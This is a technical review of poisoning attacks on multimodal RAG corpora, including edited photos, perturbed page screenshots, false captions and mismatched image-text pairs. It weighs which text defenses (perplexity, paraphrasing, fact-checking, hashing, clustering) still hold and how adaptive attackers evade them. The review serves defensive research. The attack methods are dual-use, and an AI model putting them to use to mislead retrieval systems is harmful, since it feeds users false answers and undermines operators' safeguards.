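# Whether poisoning defenses built for text retrieval protect corpora containing images

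## How images are retrieved and how they are poisoned

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a store of material, called the corpus, and gives what it finds to a language model, which uses it to answer a question. RAG lets a company's chatbot answer from the company's own manuals or records without retraining the model, and it reduces invented answers. Early systems searched only text. Multimodal RAG stores and retrieves images as well as text, and a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, writes the answer.

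Some questions need a picture. WebQA, a public set of questions about images from the web, includes one about whether the beak of a male blue-chinned sapphire, a hummingbird, is thicker than his eye is wide. Few articles would mention this, but a photograph can show it. A system that takes facts from photographs will also take them from doctored ones, which can be easy to add. Many corpora grow by crawling public sites such as Wikipedia, and an employee with upload rights can add a file to a company's corpus. Researchers call it corpus poisoning when someone plants items in a corpus to mislead the model. They have built a fair number of defenses against it, most of them for text. How well these defenses protect images depends on how the system retrieves an image and uses it to produce an answer, and on what the attacker has changed in the image.

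### From storage to answer

Before any question arrives, a neural network called an encoder converts every stored item into an embedding, a vector that represents the item. Closeness between vectors serves as a measure of relevance. When a user asks a question, the system converts it into a vector too, and a retriever ranks the stored items by their closeness to it. The k highest-scoring items, called the top-k, go to the vision-language model along with the question. Some systems first run a reranker, a slower model that rescores the leading candidates and reorders them.

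The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

sim(q, x) = E(q) · E(x) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(x)‖)

Here q is the question, x is the stored item and E is the encoder. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose a town archive holds five photographs, and a visitor asks what color the old post office's door is. The scores in this example are invented.

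| Stored photograph | Score |
|---|---|
| Old post office, front view | 0.71 |
| Old post office from across the square | 0.64 |
| New post office | 0.52 |
| Mail van | 0.37 |
| Beach at sunset | 0.08 |

With k = 3, the model receives the first three photographs, including the front view, which shows a red door. If someone uploads a copy of the front view with the door changed to green, the copy scores almost the same as the original, say 0.70, because nearly everything else in the picture is unchanged. The copy pushes the new post office out of the top three, and the model receives one image with a red door and one with a green door. With k = 1, the forgery would score 0.01 too low to be retrieved. If the archive had never contained the genuine front view, the forgery would rank first under either setting, and with k = 1 it would be the only image the model received. The size of a corpus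 therefore matters less than one might expect, because the planted item only has to outscore the genuine items that lie near the same question.

Real systems differ in what they compare with the question, and four designs cover the attacks discussed here.

In caption-based retrieval, a vision-language model writes a short description of every image at indexing time, and the retriever compares the question with these descriptions using ordinary text search. *Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of edited photographs, stresses that the caption may be used only for retrieval, while the answering model receives only the image. An attacker who uploads a picture does not control the caption, because the system writes it. However, checks that read only captions miss any falsehood in the image that the caption omits.

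Shared-embedding retrieval compares text with images directly, without captions. It uses one encoder for text and another for images, which developers train together so that a photograph and a sentence describing it have similar vectors. CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, is the best-known example. The retriever scores each photograph by the cosine similarity between its image vector and the question's text vector. Every pixel affects the image vector, so changes too faint for a person to notice can still move the picture up or down the ranking.

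A third design stores and retrieves image-text pairs as units, matching how encyclopedias and news archives usually keep pictures with text. The question may also contain a photograph, as when a tourist uploads a picture of a church and asks when it was built. Both the image and the text in a stored pair can raise the pair's retrieval score, and the answering model receives both.

The fourth design turns documents into pictures. The system renders each page of a PDF file as a screenshot and embeds the screenshot directly, so that no software has to recognize the characters or take the tables apart. As Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues (2025), in *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks*, explain, such retrievers keep up with good text retrievers on pages full of text and do better on slides. One of them, DSE, makes a single vector per page. Another, ColPali,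 keeps many vectors for each page and several for each question. For every question vector it finds the best match on the page, and it adds up those best matches (a score known as MaxSim):

S(q, I) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

where the qᵢ are the vectors of the question and the dⱼ those of the page I. A forged page therefore has to match the question part by part, which will turn out to make a difference.

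### What the attacker alters

A poisoned image is one that an attacker has planted in the corpus to mislead the answering model, alone or together with its text. To succeed, the item must rank in the top-k results for the question the attacker has chosen, and it must then lead the model to give the attacker's answer. How the attacker meets these two conditions depends on which part of the item they alter.

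A perturbed image carries small, optimized changes to its pixels, but to a person it looks like the original or a slightly noisy copy. To rank in the top k, its embedding must be close to the question's. The changes exploit the weights of a particular encoder, so the attacker needs that encoder or a close stand-in. To mislead, the same pixels must also steer the answering model, which is normally a different network. Because the changes must stay small, optimizing them for one aim limits how well they can serve the other. Images suit this kind of attack better than text does. Zhuang and colleagues note that a text encoder first looks words up in a fixed vocabulary, which prevents an attacker from adjusting the input in tiny steps, as is possible with pixel values. In a caption-based system, however, faint pixel changes can affect the ranking only by changing the caption.

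A semantic edit is a visible and plausible change to what the image shows, such as a door in another color, a different number on a sign, or a rooster with one toe fewer. It needs no access to any model. The edited picture ranks about as high as the genuine picture it was made from, as the green door did above. Liang and colleagues compared 180 pairs of original and edited pictures and found that the cosine distance (one minus the similarity) stayed below 0.2 for 98.9 percent of the pairs in shared-embedding retrieval and 88.3 percent in caption-based retrieval. To mislead, the edit has to change the specific detail the question asks about, and captions tend to miss changes that specific. When Liang and colleagues traced which parts of a rooster photograph a vision-language model drew on, they found that it attended to the whole bird when asked for a caption and to the foot when asked about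 the number of toes.

Words in an image also count as visible content if they could have been part of the scene. For example, a forged page screenshot with a false sentence printed on it changes the visible content, although its effect depends on the model's ability to read.

Some attackers leave the image unchanged and alter the attached text (the caption, summary or other metadata). The altered text both gets the item into the top-k results and misleads the answering model. The attack therefore requires a system that accepts outside text and passes it to that model. Under these conditions, *Hidden in the Metadata* (Edemacu and Shokri, 2026) reports success rates of up to 91 percent across four retrievers and two answering models.

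Finally, an attacker can manipulate the pairing of image and text. In a clean-label pair, the two match in meaning, as when a false statement about a building comes with a picture that fits the statement. In a dirty-label pair, they do not match. The attacker chooses the image only for its closeness to the question and puts the false claim in the text. Dirty-label pairs are easier to make effective but, in principle, also easier to catch, because comparing the text with the image can reveal the mismatch.

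*MM-PoisonRAG* (Ha, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes localized poison, which consists of image-text items built for one question, and globalized poison, a single item meant to spoil the answers to all questions. Localized items had a success rate of up to 56 percent for an attacker with restricted access. One globalized item reduced the system's accuracy to zero.

### How the studies count success

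Percentages like these are comparable only when they measure the same thing. Retrieval success measures how often planted items are retrieved. With k = 1, it is the share of target questions for which the planted item ranks first. With larger k, some studies report the share of retrieved items that are planted, while others count an attack as successful if at least one planted item is retrieved. Generation success is how often the model gives the attacker's answer. Many studies measure it by giving the poison directly to the model, which doesn't test whether the poison would have been retrieved. An end-to-end rate counts an attack as successful only if the poison is retrieved and the model gives the attacker's answer.

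If retrieval and generation succeeded independently, the end-to-end success rate would be the product of their separate rates. The figures from Liang and colleagues nearly match this. In their largest corpora, of 30,000 photographs, the best retrieval rate with captions was 88.0 percent, and the generation success rate against the model Kimi-K2.6 was 73.1 percent. The product is 64.3 percent, close to the 65.4 percent they measured end to end. A defense can therefore work at either step, and halving either rate roughly halves the end-to-end rate.

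Clean accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly when the corpus contains no poisoned items, and a defense must not lower it much. On the questions in *Vis-Poison*, six models averaged 83.6 percent when they received the genuine image and 49.3 percent when they received only the question. A filter that discarded every image would therefore stop the attack but lower clean accuracy by about 34 percentage points.

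The attacker's knowledge matters at least as much as the metric. A white-box attacker has access to the internals of the attacked models, which a black-box attacker lacks. An adaptive attacker also knows the defense and designs the poison to pass it. A defense that blocks only attackers who don't know about it offers little protection, so results against adaptive attackers, where available, deserve more weight than results against attackers unaware of the defense.

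### Three attacks on undefended systems

Readers need to know three attack studies to understand most of the defenses in the following sections. The studies, whose set-ups have little in common, are *Poisoned-MRAG* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which papers from 2026 cite by its newer name, MRAG-Corrupter; *One Pic is All it Takes* (Shereen, Ristea and colleagues, 2025); and *Vis-Poison*.

| | *Poisoned-MRAG* | Shereen and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
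|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Image-text pairs, 481,782 in the InfoSeek corpus | Page screenshots, 1,000 or 1,538 | Photographs, 1,000 to 30,000 |
| Planted | Five pairs per target question | One page in all | One photograph per target question |
| Altered | Image, text and their pairing | Pixels; in one variant the whole page | Visible content |
| Target questions | 50 per corpus | One, two, five or all | 1,260 |
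| Passed to the model | Top-3 | Top-1, in some tests top-5 | Top-1, in one test top-3 |

**Image-text pairs.** InfoSeek's questions are about things in photographs, such as buildings and animals, and require some outside knowledge. Without poison, the models in *Poisoned-MRAG* correctly answered 94 percent of these questions and 81 percent of those in a second collection, OVEN. With five dirty-label pairs planted per question, eight models gave the attacker's answer in 98 percent of cases on InfoSeek and 94 percent on OVEN. With clean-label pairs, the figures were 90 and 86 percent. The headline range of 0.94 to 0.98 comes from one model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on InfoSeek, with clean-label pairs at 0.94 and dirty-label pairs at 0.98.

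Requiring the image and text to agree lowers the attack's success rate by about eight percentage points, so even a perfect detector of mismatched pairs would leave open an attack that succeeds nine times in ten on InfoSeek.

The set-up favored the attacker because five planted pairs competed for three places, so poison could fill the entire top 3 and leave the model with no unpoisoned item for comparison. Each corpus also had only 50 questions, so one question is worth two points and small differences between models are meaningless. Even so, the undefended system was vulnerable. Five pairs among 481,782 is about one in 96,000, yet the volume of unpoisoned material did not keep them from being retrieved.

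**Page screenshots.** Shereen and colleagues limited their attacker to one page. In the white-box tests, they started from an arbitrary page irrelevant to every question and let each pixel value change by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale. They tested three encoders (ColPali, GME and the large version of CLIP) with three small open answering models of two to four billion parameters. ColPali and GME were built or tuned for document pages.

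When the attacker targeted a single question, CLIP ranked the planted page first every time. GME did so in 60 to 80 percent of runs and ColPali in 40 to 60 percent, though the page nearly always made the top five. Each figure comes from five runs with different starting pages, so 60 percent means three out of five. To test generation, the study gave the model the planted page as the only image and measured how similar its reply was to the attacker's answer, with 1 meaning identical wording, rather than reporting a success rate. Average similarity ranged from 0.89 to 1.00 with CLIP, from 0.97 to 1.00 with GME and from 0.55 to 0.80 with ColPali, where the conflict between the two aims was most visible. These scores are not comparable with the percentages in the other two studies. Failed attacks can also score well above zero. Those that did not transfer from one set of models to another still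 scored about 0.46, probably because a true and a false answer to the same question share most of their words.

The pixel attack failed without access to the attacked models. Pages optimized on other encoders and answering models never entered the top five. Asking a commercial image generator for a suitable page worked to some extent. Pages from Gemini 2.5 Flash came first in 60 to 100 percent of runs but hardly changed the answers, while pages from GPT-5 came first in only 20 to 40 percent but changed the answers much more, with average similarities between 0.63 and 0.88. Shereen and colleagues attribute this partial success to the text printed on the generated pages. This suggests that the black-box threat to page corpora comes more from ordinary forged documents than from invisible noise.

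They also tried a universal page, meant to come up for every question and make the model refuse to reply. An item like this, close to very many questions at once, is called a hub. With CLIP, the page came first for 90 to 98 percent of questions that the attacker had not used in making it. With ColPali and GME, it never came first, and it reached the top five for 5 to 19 percent. The most alarming results are therefore for CLIP, which few operators would pick for document pages because it retrieves them poorly. Before any attack, it put a relevant page first for 21 percent of the questions, compared with 67 percent for ColPali and 58 percent for GME.

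That is not enough to call ColPali safe, because Zhuang and colleagues got a single perturbed page into its top ten for 26.4 percent of questions that the attacker had not seen, and into DSE's for 41.9 percent. Their corpus held roughly 1.2 million Wikipedia pages. They counted ten places rather than five and allowed changes that a reader could notice, which probably explains much of the difference from the earlier result. They did not connect an answering model, so nobody knows how many of those placements would have produced a false answer.

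Shereen and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker. A simple precaution is to pass five pages to the model rather than one, so that four honest pages might outweigh the forged one. With CLIP as the encoder and SmolVLM as the answering model, this seemed to stop the universal page, as the similarity between the model's answer and the attacker's reply fell from 0.93 to −0.02. But when the attacker prepared the page for a context of five, the similarity rose back to 0.54.

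**Edited photographs.** Liang and colleagues restricted the attacker most tightly and used the most recent models. Six models wrote answers, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attacker plants one edited photograph per question, controls no text, and knows nothing about the system's retriever, captioner or answering model. The questions come from WebQA, and the corpora consist of everyday photographs from two standard collections, COCO and Flickr30k.

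The attack succeeded less often in larger corpora but still worked for most questions. With captions by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the edited picture ranked first for 92.8 percent of questions among 1,000 COCO photographs, 85.2 percent among 10,000 and 79.8 percent among 30,000. With captions by Llama 4 Scout, the rate at 30,000 was only 57.2 percent, presumably because vaguer captions make all pictures harder to retrieve, including the attacker's. With shared-embedding retrieval, the rate at that size ranged from 66.8 to 87.7 percent, depending on the encoder and the collection.

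With 30,000 photographs, the attack succeeded end to end for 40.2 to 65.4 percent of questions. These rates are well below those in *Poisoned-MRAG*, but the attacker here had one item instead of five and no text.

The rates count only pictures that passed a check confirming that the edit supported the false answer. One round of editing produced 4,416 such pictures from 6,046 questions, or 73 percent. Excluding the failures is defensible because an attacker can discard them and try again, but counting them would lower the range to very roughly 29 to 48 percent. The model that checked the edits, Gemma 4-31B, also graded the answers. The biggest reason for caution is the choice of corpora. COCO and Flickr30k contain street scenes, kitchens and pets, so when a question concerns a particular monument, few other pictures compete with the edited one. This corresponds to the case in the archive example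 where nobody had stored the genuine front view. The study did not build a corpus with several genuine photographs of the same subject, which would be harder to attack.

How often the model gives the attacker's answer depends heavily on what the edit changes. Color changes succeeded in 86.9 percent of cases and object replacements in 83.0 percent, compared with 58.0 percent for altered counts and 53.9 percent for altered layouts. Liang and colleagues suspect that count and layout edits require the answering model to reason more exactly about numbers or space. If so, models resist these edits partly because they misread the picture, and better models could be easier to fool.

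Knowing the answer protected the models only a little. Liang and colleagues first asked each question without a picture, then looked at the cases that the model had answered correctly from its training. In 62.4 percent of those cases, the six models switched from the right answer to the attacker's when shown the edited photograph.

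## What text defenses assume and where images break it

The first defenses against corpus poisoning responded to an attack on text. *PoisonedRAG*, by Wei Zou, Runpeng Geng and colleagues (released in 2024, presented at USENIX Security 2025), showed that a few planted passages could make a language model give an answer the attacker chose. Shereen and colleagues call it the first poisoning attack on text RAG. Each planted passage has one part that resembles the target question, so that the retriever ranks the passage highly, and another that leads the model to the false answer. Later attack studies, including those on images, adopted this separation of retrieval from generation.

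Each of the early text defenses relies on one of three weaknesses in poisoned passages. If a program has tuned the words, they may read oddly. If the passage was built around one question, it may depend on how that question is worded. And the passage states its falsehood in plain language, so anyone can check it.

| Defense | What it assumes | How an image escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Machine-optimized text reads oddly | A language model assigns no probability to pixels |
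| Query paraphrasing | The planted item depends on the question's exact wording | An image's embedding need not depend on the wording |
| Text moderation and fact-checking | A checker can read the false claim | The caption may omit the detail that misleads |

The *PoisonedRAG* attack does poorly when images count toward the ranking. *Poisoned-MRAG* ran it as a baseline, adding a computer-generated image to each planted text. Retrieval success was 5 percent on InfoSeek and 29 percent on OVEN, and the model gave the attacker's answer to none of the InfoSeek questions and 2 percent of the OVEN ones. The generated images were apparently not similar enough to the photographs that come with the questions. So a system that ranks images and text together already resists some text poison without any defense. In the attacks that remain, the image helps the attack, and text defenses were not designed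 for that.

### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model reads the text from left to right and gives each word a probability based on the words before it:

PPL(w₁ … w_N) = exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

Here N is the number of words (strictly, tokens, the word pieces that models work with), and p is the probability the model assigned to the word that came next. If every word in a five-word sentence has a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. If one of the five words is out of place and has a probability of only one in 100,000, the perplexity rises to about 63. A filter computes the perplexity of each passage and discards those above a threshold, which the operator sets by looking at clean text.

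The filter is suited to catching attacks that search for any string of words with the right embedding, because such a search tends to produce strings nobody would write. It has little to detect when a language model writes the poison. Edemacu and Shokri's attack changes only the text beside an image. They had GPT-4.1 mini write candidate captions and then chose among them, so every planted caption was ordinary prose.

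The study that introduced localized and globalized poison tested a perplexity filter on the system's answers under both attacks. With the threshold set at the highest value seen on clean data, the filter flagged nothing. That threshold is lenient, since a single odd answer can set it. With the threshold lowered to the average, the filter flagged 24 to 33 percent of the poisoned cases and 31 to 33 percent of the clean ones, which is no better than guessing. A separate test in the study combined the perplexity of the stored text with a check for perturbed pixels. At a setting meant to flag 5 percent of clean items by mistake, the combination caught between 3 and 10 percent of the planted items.

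Perplexity can't be computed for an image in the same way, because a vision-language model turns the picture into a series of vectors and predicts only the words that follow. It never assigns probabilities to the pixels. Measuring the perplexity of a caption instead doesn't separate forged pictures from genuine ones, because the system's own model writes the caption and produces fluent sentences for both. The closest equivalent for images is a detector that looks for traces of noise or editing, which is a different tool with its own errors.

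### Paraphrasing the question

Paraphrasing came from chatbot security, where rewording a user's prompt can break a malicious instruction hidden in it. In retrieval, the question itself is harmless. A language model rephrases it before the search because a poisoned item tuned to the original wording may then drop out of the top k.

In the town archive from the earlier example, the visitor's question about the old post office's door might be reworded as "Which color did they paint the door of the former post office?" This moves the question's vector slightly, and the score of the forged photograph with the green door drops from 0.70 to, say, 0.68. The genuine front view is almost the same picture, so its score also drops, from 0.71 to about 0.69, and the order doesn't change. Rewording demotes a planted item only if its score depends more on the phrasing than its genuine rivals' scores do,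 which is unlikely for a semantic edit. Liang and colleagues did not include paraphrasing in their defense tests, but there is no obvious reason it would have helped.

The table gives success rates, in percent, for other kinds of poison before and after paraphrasing. MultimodalQA is a collection of questions about text, tables and images. In all rows for MultimodalQA and WebQA, CLIP is the retriever and LLaVA, an open vision-language model, writes the answers.

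| Planted item | Questions | Retrieval success | Generation success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label pairs | InfoSeek | 97 → 79 | 94 → 74 |
| Clean-label pairs | OVEN | 95 → 95 | 88 → 87 |
| Dirty-label pairs | InfoSeek | 100 → 100 | 98 → 95 |
| Dirty-label pairs | OVEN | 100 → 100 | 96 → 95 |
| Localized pair, attacker knows the retriever | MultimodalQA | 89 → 86 | 57 → 51 |
| Localized pair, black-box | MultimodalQA | 36 → 40 | 22 → 25 |
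| False caption, unaltered image | MultimodalQA | 40 → 41 | 40 → 38 |
| False caption, unaltered image | WebQA | 89 → 89 | 52 → 50 |

Only the first row shows a real gain, and even there the attack works three times in four. The first four rows come from *Poisoned-MRAG*, where GPT-4 wrote five new versions of each question. Another experiment in the same study may explain why InfoSeek differs from OVEN. When the planted text of the clean-label pairs no longer contained the question's wording, retrieval success fell from 97 to 42 percent on InfoSeek but only from 95 to 71 percent on OVEN. The pairs aimed at InfoSeek therefore depended more on the wording, so paraphrasing the question could make them less likely to be retrieved.

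The dirty-label pairs are the clearest case of an image breaking a text defense. Rephrasing the questions hardly affected these pairs because their images were identical to the photographs in the questions. The system can rephrase a tourist's typed question about a church, but it still searches with the tourist's photograph, and a planted copy of that photograph matches it perfectly.

One possible defense is to leave the photograph out of the search and rank by text alone. *Poisoned-MRAG* tested this on 20 InfoSeek questions. The success rate of the dirty-label attack fell from 100 to 40 percent and that of the clean-label attack from 95 to 75 percent, but clean accuracy also fell, from 95 to 15 percent. A question such as "when was this built?" retrieves nothing useful without its picture. Ranking by the photograph alone reduced clean accuracy slightly less, to 35 percent, but the dirty-label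 attack still succeeded 85 percent of the time.

Paraphrasing questions mostly failed to stop perturbed pages, even though the attacker tunes their pixels to the embeddings of particular questions. Shereen and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, rephrase all their questions, then tested the white-box pages they had prepared for the original wording. Retrieval and generation stayed the same for both single-question and universal pages, except that single-question pages aimed at ColPali ranked first in 60 percent of runs before paraphrasing and 20 percent after.

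That is a drop from three runs to one out of five, so it may be luck, but there is a plausible mechanism. ColPali's score depends on each of the question's vectors separately, so a page tuned to those vectors can lose more of its score when the wording changes. CLIP encodes the whole question as a single vector, and two phrasings of the same question probably have similar vectors. The assumption also fails for a universal page, because that page was never tuned to a particular wording.

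An attacker who expects paraphrasing can also target several wordings at once. None of these studies tested exactly that, but Shereen and colleagues prepared pages for clusters of five related questions, all with the same intended reply. These pages ranked first for 80 to 88 percent of the targeted questions with CLIP, but only 20 to 24 percent with GME and 12 to 20 percent with ColPali, although they still reached the top five more than half the time. Five wordings of one question should lie closer together than five separate questions, so the adaptive attacker's task is probably easier than the one tested. CLIP users therefore have little reason to rely on paraphrasing. With ColPali, it might still offer some protection, at least where the system passes on only the first result.

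The last two rows of the table show that paraphrasing also fails when the poison is text. Edemacu and Shokri tested four retrievers with two answering models on two collections, 16 combinations in all. The attack's success rate fell in 15 of them, by at most 4.5 points, and rose slightly in the other. Retrieval of the poison changed by at most 1.3 points and increased more often than it decreased. A modern text encoder places sentences by meaning, so a false caption about the right subject stays close to the question however it is phrased, which makes the assumption about exact wording weak even for text.

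Even the small fall in attack success may not reflect protection. On MultimodalQA, the share of correct answers under attack also fell in seven of the eight combinations, by up to 3.9 points. Edemacu and Shokri score answers by exact match, so both rates may have fallen because rewording the question led the model to word its answers differently.

Their success rate must include some accidental matches, because it counts an answer as the attacker's whenever that answer appears anywhere in the planted caption. With the retriever SigLIP on WebQA, the planted caption reached the model for only 11 percent of questions, yet the reported success rate was 24 to 25 percent. The localized poison study also put false captions beside original images, on MultimodalQA with CLIP and LLaVA. Retrieval success was similar, at 43 percent, but the model gave the attacker's answer to fewer than 5 percent of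 questions, compared with 40 percent in the table. The captions differed, and the way each team presented them to the model may have too, but a stricter count would probably have narrowed the gap. It would hardly change the conclusion about paraphrasing, because the retrieval figures do not depend on how answers are counted.

Paraphrasing also did little against localized attacks in the paper that introduced them. GPT-4o mini wrote five rewordings, and one was chosen at random. With or without a reranker, the share of questions that got the attacker's answer fell by at most 7 points, or nine of 125 questions. Against globalized poison made with access only to the retriever, the system still answered only 6 to 10 percent of questions correctly after paraphrasing.

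### Checking what the caption states

The third assumption, that a moderator or fact-checker can read the false claim, is the most reasonable, because anyone who plants a false claim in text has to write it out. The natural way to extend this to images is to have a model describe each picture and run the usual text checks on the description.

Liang and colleagues built such a checker and tested it on 180 of their edited photographs. GPT-5.4 first wrote a caption for each one. A jailbreak detector from OpenAI's Guardrails software, running on GPT-5, then looked for attempts to manipulate the model. Finally, Qwen3.6-Plus checked the caption's claims against the web. Together, these steps blocked 41 of the photographs (22.78 percent), and the other 139 would have entered the corpus.

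Most of the captions presumably left out the altered detail, as with the rooster's missing toe. A caption such as "a rooster standing on grass" is true, so a fact-checker would find no error in it. A better captioner would not necessarily fix this, because a photograph contains far more details than a short description can list, and the attacker chooses which one to change.

Even if a longer caption mentions that the old post office has a green door, the fact-checker still needs a source that gives the real color, and the web may not have one, just as few articles describe the hummingbird's beak. Text-based fact-checking is therefore likely to be weakest on the questions where the images matter most. It should do better with landmarks and other well-documented subjects.

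The 22.78 percent figure also probably overstates how well the defense works. Liang and colleagues wanted edits whose captions would look harmless, but their procedure accepted a picture as soon as it supported the false answer, without checking what a captioner would write. An attacker who knew of the checker could discard the edits that captions reveal. The published rate covers only poisoned pictures, and before switching the same chain on, an operator would also need to know how many genuine photographs it would reject.

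### When the payload is text

Text checks did much better against attacks that put their payload in text. Liang and colleagues applied several earlier attacks to the same samples and ran the same checker on the resulting text. The checker blocked every item from PoisonedEye, a 2025 attack on image-text pairs by Chenyang Zhang and colleagues that relies on written instructions to the model. It also often blocked *PoisonedRAG* and the localized and globalized attacks, which state false evidence directly. A system that accepts captions or articles from outsiders therefore has good reason to keep its text defenses, because without them an attacker could go back to these easier methods.

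A caption-based system can also block the payload by passing only the image to the answering model, so that false text attached to an upload never reaches the model. This works for collections where the photographs alone contain the answers. It would considerably reduce accuracy on a collection like InfoSeek, where the answer often depends on background knowledge that the picture doesn't show.

Dirty-label pairs carry their payload in text, so a checker can in principle read it, but the text may be true on its own. One example in *Poisoned-MRAG* uses a photograph of the White House with "Buckingham Palace" as the attacker's answer. An accurate paragraph about Buckingham Palace would pass a fact-check because the error lies only in pairing it with that photograph.

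Text defenses may work better on forged page screenshots than on photographs. Shereen and colleagues attribute the partial success of pages made by commercial image generators to the words printed on them, which software can transcribe. A defender could run moderation and fact-checking on the transcript. This gives up some of the convenience of storing pages as images, and it doesn't protect against pixel perturbations, which leave the printed words unchanged. Fact-checking also has the same limits here as it does for ordinary text. A forged company report with one wrong sales figure reads normally and contains no instructions, and the only document that contradicts it may be the genuine report in the same corpus.

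## Duplicate, cluster and hub filters over stored images

Statistical filters compare stored items with one another without checking what they claim. They look for copies, unusually tight groups, and items that turn up in far too many searches. Because these filters work on files or embeddings, an operator can run most of them on images with little change, unlike the text checks. They work only if the poison leaves a statistical trace, which depends on how many items the attacker plants and how many questions each item targets.

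### Removing copies

An attacker who plants five items for one question may use the same picture in all five. To find such copies, the system computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of every image file and deletes any item whose hash has already occurred. *Poisoned-MRAG* tested this with SHA-256, a standard 256-bit cryptographic hash.

Duplicate removal had no effect on the clean-label pairs, because each had its own computer-generated image with its own pixel changes, so no two files were the same. The five dirty-label pairs for a question all carried an exact copy of the photograph in that question, and four of the five were removed. Retrieval success, counted here as the share of the three retrieved places that poison filled, fell from 100 to 33 percent on both collections, so the surviving pair still took one of the three places every time. Generation success fell from 98 to 54 percent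 on InfoSeek and from 96 to 78 percent on OVEN. The share of correct answers rose from 2 to 42 percent on InfoSeek but only from 2 to 12 percent on OVEN, a difference that the study doesn't explain.

The study also does not report clean accuracy for this test. The loss in accuracy may be small, but the same portrait can legitimately appear in two encyclopedia articles, and deleting one of the image-text pairs also deletes its text. Keeping both texts with a single copy of the image would avoid this, but it would also keep the attacker's text.

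Even this partial success depends on the attacker inserting identical copies. SHA-256 gives unrelated hashes to files that differ in a single bit. If the attacker changes a different pixel in each copy, or saves each at a slightly different quality, the five files have five different hashes but almost exactly the same embedding. *Poisoned-MRAG* did not test this, but the attack would almost certainly return to its original success rates.

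A perceptual hash gives similar fingerprints to pictures that look alike. A stored image r and a new image q count as a match when

s(f(r), f(q)) ≥ τ

where f computes the hash, s measures how similar two hashes are, and τ is a threshold that the operator sets. Online platforms use such hashes, including Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Meta's PDQ, to recognize pictures they have already removed. They would catch a copy with one altered pixel. Cropping can still defeat the simpler ones, because, as *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) explains, it shifts the blocks of pixels from which they compute the hash.

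The evidence on deliberate evasion comes from content moderation, where people try to re-upload banned pictures, not from retrieval corpora. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested eight perceptual hashes based on neural networks in *Double Down on Defense*. White-box attackers avoided a match in 98.6 percent of attempts on average, and black-box attackers in 20.6 percent. The study's own defense, DualShield, reduced these rates to 11.8 and 1.3 percent, even though the white-box attackers knew about it.

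DualShield has two parts, and only the second suits a corpus. The first adds faint changes to a picture before its owner publishes it, which makes later evasion harder. In corpus poisoning, the attacker supplies all the copies, so nobody can prepare them this way. The second part compares many noisy versions of the two pictures and takes the majority result, which an operator could do at upload. DualShield's mathematical guarantee is narrow, covering only changes with a total size (Euclidean length) of up to about 0.3. For a picture 224 pixels square with pixel values from 0 to 1, a change of that size, spread evenly, moves each value by about 0.2 on the 0–255 scale, whereas Shereen and colleagues allowed their attacker to move each value by up to 8.

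Against dirty-label pairs, a perfect perceptual hash could do no better than SHA-256 did against exact copies, because one pair per question would remain. It might do better against a semantic edit, but only if the corpus already holds the genuine photograph. In the town archive, the forged front view with the green door is a near-copy of the genuine one, so a rule that keeps the older of two matching pictures would reject the forgery. The same rule would reject an honest photograph taken after the town had repainted the door. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) describes attacks that alter one picture until its hash matches that of another, so an attacker could also use the rule to keep out a genuine photograph by uploading such a decoy first.

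### Removing tight groups

When a language model writes five passages in support of one false answer, they usually resemble one another more than five genuine passages do. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses this similarity in the first stage of a two-stage defense for text. After the retriever fetches the top-k passages, K-means clustering splits their embeddings into two groups, and the defense treats a very dense group as suspect. K-means places two center points, assigns every passage to the nearer one, moves each center to the average of its passages, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

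K-means set to two groups always splits the passages in two, even if all of them are genuine. *TrustRAG* therefore also computes ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order, and keeps groups whose passages overlap too little to be variations on one text. ROUGE-L has no direct equivalent for photographs. An operator could compare their captions instead, but captions of five genuine photographs of the same church would share most of their words.

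Zhou and colleagues designed the clustering stage to leave a single planted passage to the second stage, in which the language model checks the retrieved passages against its internal knowledge. They tested three attacks on three question sets, with one planted passage per question and Mistral Nemo 12B writing the answers. Clustering alone lowered the attack success rate in four of the nine combinations, raised it in four and left one unchanged, while clean accuracy fell by three or four points. Adding the second stage reduced the attack success rate to between 6 and 13 percent and restored clean accuracy.

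*SeCon-RAG* (2025) applies K-means to the whole corpus before retrieval and drops documents that are too close to a cluster's center. That looks risky for photographs, since the most photographed buildings presumably form some of the tightest clusters.

A newer text filter is more refined. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, retrieve ten passages where an ordinary system would take five, and drop near-copies, meaning passages with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 to a higher-ranked one. They then measure how far each remaining passage lies from its nearest neighbor, sort these distances and look for the largest gap between two consecutive values. The middle of that gap becomes the threshold for merging passages into groups, unless it exceeds a fixed cap, in which case no grouping takes place. Every group C of three or more passages gets a score:

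S(C) = cos(q, μ) · log(|C| + 1) · 1/(σ + ε)

Here q is the question's embedding, μ the center of the group, |C| the number of passages in it and σ their average distance from the center. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. A group scores high if it is relevant, large and tightly clustered, and the filter removes the group with the highest score.

In one of the study's examples, the question is what an international football federation voted Peter Schmeichel, a goalkeeper, in 1992. Five planted passages describe him as the world's best defender. Each is between 0.32 and 0.36 from its nearest neighbor, while the other five passages are at least 0.61 from theirs. The threshold falls at 0.49, so the planted passages form a group, which the filter removes. The model then answers correctly.

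With five planted passages per question, GuardRAG reduced the attack's success rate on HotpotQA, a collection of questions about Wikipedia, from 30 to 8 percent for GPT-4o and from 77 to 6 percent for Llama-2-13B. Jiao and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the defense. Writing the five passages as two groups, of three and two, left the success rate at 6 percent. An attacker who produced 15 candidates and used the filter's feedback to pick five scattered ones succeeded 23 percent of the time, well below the 77 percent without a defense, though accuracy under this attack was only 64 percent.

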